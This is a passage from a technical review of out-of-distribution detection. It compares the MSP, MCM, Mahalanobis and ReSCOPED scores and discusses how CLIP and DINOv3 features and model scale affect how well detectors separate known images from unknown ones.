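Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition so that the number of examples needed can depend on the data. They proved that even then, a lack of overlap between ID and OOD inputs is not enough. But if ID and OOD inputs are always more than a distance τ apart, their general procedure leads to a simple detector that accepts an input if it lies within τ of a training example and rejects it otherwise. This detector never accepts an OOD input, and it accepts more of the ID inputs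 as the training set grows.

That rule resembles the nearest-neighbour score and does not use class probabilities. It also needs a space in which known and unknown images are far apart. The overlap between cats and dogs in the ResNet-18's features shows that a classifier does not always provide one.

### Does the objection apply to failure detection?

The objection mostly does not apply if every image belongs to a known class. The probability formula then reduces to the chance that the predicted label is right, which is what a calibrated MSP estimates. This fits the earlier finding that MSP is hard to beat at detecting a classifier's mistakes on known classes.

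If unknown images are also present, a dog confidently labelled "truck" is an error that MSP misses in both tasks. When an image has several valid labels, whether a low MSP is correct depends on how the user defines a mistake. If the classifier splits its confidence between "keyboard" and "mouse", a low MSP is a correct warning that the prediction may not match the dataset's single label, but a false alarm if both labels are acceptable.

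### Does a vision-language model avoid it?

Li and colleagues' argument assumes that the model had no reason to learn what distinguishes unknown classes from known ones. CLIP did have a reason, because its training texts described far more than cars and trucks. Its features may therefore separate dogs from trucks even if the user lists only "car" and "truck". But MCM still compares the image only with those two names. Suppose four photographs have these similarities:

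| Photograph | "Car" | "Truck" | MCM at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery truck (known) | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.5175 |
| Pickup truck (known) | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.5025 |
| Dog (unknown) | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.5025 |
| Tractor (unknown) | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.5200 |

MCM correctly ranks the dog below the delivery truck. But the pickup truck gets the same score as the dog because the pickup matches both "car" and "truck" well, and the tractor scores highest because it matches "truck" much better than "car". MSP makes the same two kinds of error, giving low scores to ambiguous known images and high scores to unknown images that clearly match one class best. CLIP may represent tractors well, but MCM does not use that information unless "tractor" is one of the names compared.

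*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) divides zero-shot methods into those that add words or prompts for unknown images, such as NegLabel, and those that use only the known class names, such as MCM. Lee and colleagues found that subtracting an image's similarity to an OOD prompt from its highest similarity to a known class name better separated known from unknown images. But in a two-dimensional plot of CLIP's image features, the Textures images lay close to the ImageNet images.

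The objection therefore applies more to the MCM score than to the features. The Fi-ImageNet-1k results support this, since adding the true names of the unknown classes removed most of the errors. The features can also be the problem, as in the earlier tests on satellite images and textures, which Humblot-Renaux and colleagues call cases of "zero-shot shift".

A network can fail to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) images even if it saw similar ones in pre-training. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) tested networks on such images and found that detection was much worse when a linear boundary could not separate them well. The paper recommends detecting them from the features, without relying on the boundaries between the known classes. Li and colleagues write that pre-training on varied data does help, and that examples similar to the OOD images reduce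 the "misspecification of the MSP approach".

### Does scale solve the problem?

Confidence scores are more useful on larger models with more pre-training. In Li and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-OOD, MSP's FPR95 fell from 83.2% with a ResNet-18 to 56.2% with the largest DINOv2 model, and MaxLogit's fell further, from 84.6% to 44.8%. But the best of six scores, including MSP, Mahalanobis and ViM, performed worse than the Oracle at every scale.

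Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026). They tested 59 combinations of a frozen model and a detection task, 51 with images and 8 with text. Both of their detectors learn from in-distribution examples without class labels, and one is the single-average version of the Mahalanobis score described earlier.

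The other detector, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model to remove noise from the ID features. This model estimates s, the direction and rate at which features become more probable, and κ, a measure of how s changes nearby. The detector computes

T = ‖s‖²/κ

and flags values of T that are rare among ID images. For a standard bell-shaped distribution in d dimensions, ‖s‖² is the squared distance from the centre, which is usually close to d, and κ equals d. Typical points therefore have a T of about 1. The centre itself has a T of 0, so the detector would flag it even though it is the point of highest density.

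The hardest image test used 200 ImageNet classes as known and SSB-hard and NINCO as near-OOD. The table gives the average AUROC for three sizes of DINOv3:

| DINOv3 model | Mahalanobis | ReSCOPED | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70.7% | 61.4% | 9.3 points |
| Base | 79.7% | 83.4% | 3.7 points |
| Large | 88.7% | 88.2% | 0.5 points |

Both detectors generally improved with scale, and the choice between them came to matter little. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, moving from the small model to the large one raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 86.4% to 97.0%, but lowered it against house numbers from 99.7% to 98.3%.

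The results address part of the objection by showing that features learned without class labels can support good detection without OOD examples. DINOv3 learned its features from a large collection of images without such labels, so it was not limited to distinctions among the known classes. Barkley and colleagues did not test MSP or MCM, however, so their results do not show that a confidence score can detect unfamiliar images as well. Both of their detectors measure how typical an image's features are. Li and colleagues also object to this approach, because an unknown image can have typical features.

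The shrinking difference between the detectors is also weak evidence that they use all the available information, since two detectors can agree because they miss the same images. Even with the large model, about 11% of the pairs in the ImageNet test were in the wrong order. Barkley and colleagues did not compare the detectors with an oracle given OOD examples, and they list harder shifts and other kinds of detectors as future work.
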